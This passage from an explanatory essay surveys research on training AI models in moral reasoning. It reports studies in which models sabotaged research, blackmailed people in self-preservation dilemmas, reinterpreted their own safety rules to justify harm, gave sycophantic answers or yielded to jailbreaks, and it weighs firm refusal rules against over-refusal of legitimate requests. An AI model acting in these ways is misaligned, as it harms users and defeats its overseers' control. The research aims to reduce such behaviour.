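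Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions in the training data. The second and third rows of the table support this, because the agent behaved well in both sets of examples and only the quality of its reasoning differed. A result from the advice data also supports the conclusion. In the last stage of preparing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, describes how the model should behave. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

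However, the added reasoning was slanted towards following rules. To produce the best examples for the third row, the researchers told the model to be "deeply opposed to deception or deviating from established guidelines and regulations", then removed this instruction before training. The model may therefore have learned to respect rules more rather than to understand them better. None of the tests changes a morally relevant fact to see whether the model's behaviour changes, so they can't separate these explanations, and a model that always left things as they were would pass.

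One comparison in the study does resemble a minimal pair. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It therefore failed by Hare's standard, since a name can't make a moral difference. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a story and acted as machines do in science fiction. To counter this, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a similar experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But even the newer Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

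The clearest evidence that explanations affect what a model learns comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The team first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Since the statements were identical, the explanations must have caused the difference. The method would presumably teach bad reasons just as well, so somebody still has to supply good ones.

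Li and colleagues then wrote principles about self-preservation and tested two larger models on dilemmas like the blackmail case. Training on documents about the principles and then on good answers cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on good answers with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%. In the second model, the difference between the two methods nearly disappeared when the researchers used far more training examples.

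Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, so they can't rule out others in which Claude would do something harmful. They also don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Explaining principles seems to be one of the better methods available, but developers can't assume it will work in situations they haven't tested.

Companies have to decide how much to teach a model clear, detailed rules and how much to cultivate values and judgement that it can apply in context. Li and colleagues think this choice explains some of the differences between the 2025 versions of Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The two approaches can be combined. Claude's constitution allows more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice or cybersecurity, but these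 should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Such documents describe what a company intends, but they don't show how far its models act on the principles.

### Training for consistency itself

Developers can also train directly against flips. Alex Irpan and colleagues did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They collected a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the question included something irrelevant, such as the user's opinion or text designed to get around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). In a second method, they trained the model's internal activity to match between the two versions of the question. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, and the first worked better against jailbreaks.

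Consistency training is attractive for moral questions because nobody has to know the right verdict. A developer could take van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retold quarrels and train a model to give each retelling the verdict it gave the original. But the training would also copy the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 70% of the original stories and 70% of the retellings, and its two verdicts differ in 20% of the pairs. After perfect consistency training, the flip rate is zero, but the model is still wrong 30% of the time and its verdicts are no better grounded. Before the training, a tester could have used the f/2 bound to show that at least 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but afterwards comparing the verdicts would reveal no errors.

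The developer also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. If the training treated added sentences like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" as irrelevant, the model would learn to ignore a fact that may count against the narrator. The model might also learn to be vague, since it could answer "it depends" to every version of a story.

A better training set would contain both kinds of minimal pair. The model would have to keep its verdict when only the narrator's style changes and revise it when the new version adds that the lie cost a friend their job. Someone would have to decide which facts matter and whether each one makes the act better or worse, so this training would lose the main advantage of Irpan and colleagues' method.

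### Revising principles and verdicts together

All of these methods take something as fixed, whether it is the judge's feedback, the company's principles or the model's first answer. Rawls's reflective equilibrium treats everything as open to revision. For a machine, the procedure might go like this:

1. Collect the machine's verdicts on many cases and discard any that change with repetition or wording. (Rawls similarly discarded judgements that people make when they are hesitant, upset or frightened.)
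2. Look for principles that account for the remaining verdicts.
3. Where a principle and a verdict clash, revise whichever has less support.
4. Apply the revised principles to new cases, and repeat until nothing changes.

Some existing systems revise either rules or judgements to fit the other, but not both. Baum and colleagues' agent revises its rules when they clash with the judge's verdicts, but the judge never reconsiders a verdict because of the rules. When Claude prepared the advice data, it revised its answers to fit the constitution but did not change the constitution. Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi with symbolic moral reasoning. According to Jahn and colleagues, this made Delphi more consistent and more robust to adversarial questions.

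The third step is the hardest to automate. Suppose a machine has 990 verdicts condemning people who broke reasonable rules and 10 excusing people who broke unjust ones. If it makes as few changes as possible, it will adopt the principle that breaking rules is always wrong and reverse the 10 exceptions. Many people would keep the exceptions and revise the principle, because they are more certain that an unjust rule can lack authority than that breaking a rule is always wrong. The machine would need a measure of how much each verdict should count. Its own confidence is a doubtful measure, since a model can be confident of something merely because its training data repeated it often.

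A system that judges by reasons would also need to remember its revisions. A chatbot that gives up a principle in one conversation will normally start the next with the old principle, unless it keeps a record or its developers retrain it. Even within one conversation, it may be unclear what the chatbot has given up. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then challenged its answer with morally loaded language and with an imagined research finding that undermined one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly withdraw the claims it could no longer support. The evidence is a close reading of a single short answer, so it can't show how often models do this.

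The revised principle would then have to change what the machine does. In a system that follows explicit rules, this happens automatically. A language model could state the new principle and go on judging as before, so a tester would have to compare its verdicts on new cases before and after the revision.

A machine that started with prejudiced verdicts could reach equilibrium and end up with a coherent set of prejudices. Two machines with different starting points might both reach equilibrium and still disagree. People face the same problem, but other people can challenge them, as Marius did when he asked his mother to imagine him in hiding. A machine that only compared its own verdicts and principles would miss any objection that neither contained.

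### Where firm rules are safer

Hare defended firm rules because people lack time and tend to favour themselves. With machines, the harm from a rare error can be a stronger argument for such rules. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for help with a dangerous laboratory technique, and ten of them come from people planning an attack. Refusing a legitimate request does 1 unit of harm, and helping an attacker does L units. A rule of refusing everyone does 999,990 units of harm. A model that uses its judgement refuses 5% of the legitimate requests and helps one of the ten attackers, so it does about 50,000 + L units of harm. The rule is better if L is more than about 950,000.

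Attackers can also try again. If each attacker rewords the request 20 times, and each wording has an independent 10% chance of working, then 88% of attackers, or nearly nine of the ten, will succeed at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The rule then becomes better once L exceeds about 108,000. An attack that could kill thousands of people is well above that threshold. Helping a tenant get around a housing rule that may turn out to be fair is far below it, so this argument can't justify most of the refusals that Pattison and colleagues recorded.

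A firm rule still requires judgement about which cases it covers. A model with a rule against helping to build weapons has to recognise a weapon even when the user calls it something else. It also has to apply the rule honestly. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful acts, much as people read a principle loosely to excuse themselves.

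Li and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. They trained two models on five bare rules, on the same rules with explanations, and on the same rules expanded into many detailed sub-rules. The versions with explanations and sub-rules were equally long. The first model misused its rules 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. For the second model, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. Developers can therefore keep a rule firm and still teach the reasons for it. However, both models had about 32 billion parameters and the tests covered only one kind of misconduct, so it is unclear whether explanations have the same advantage in much more capable models.
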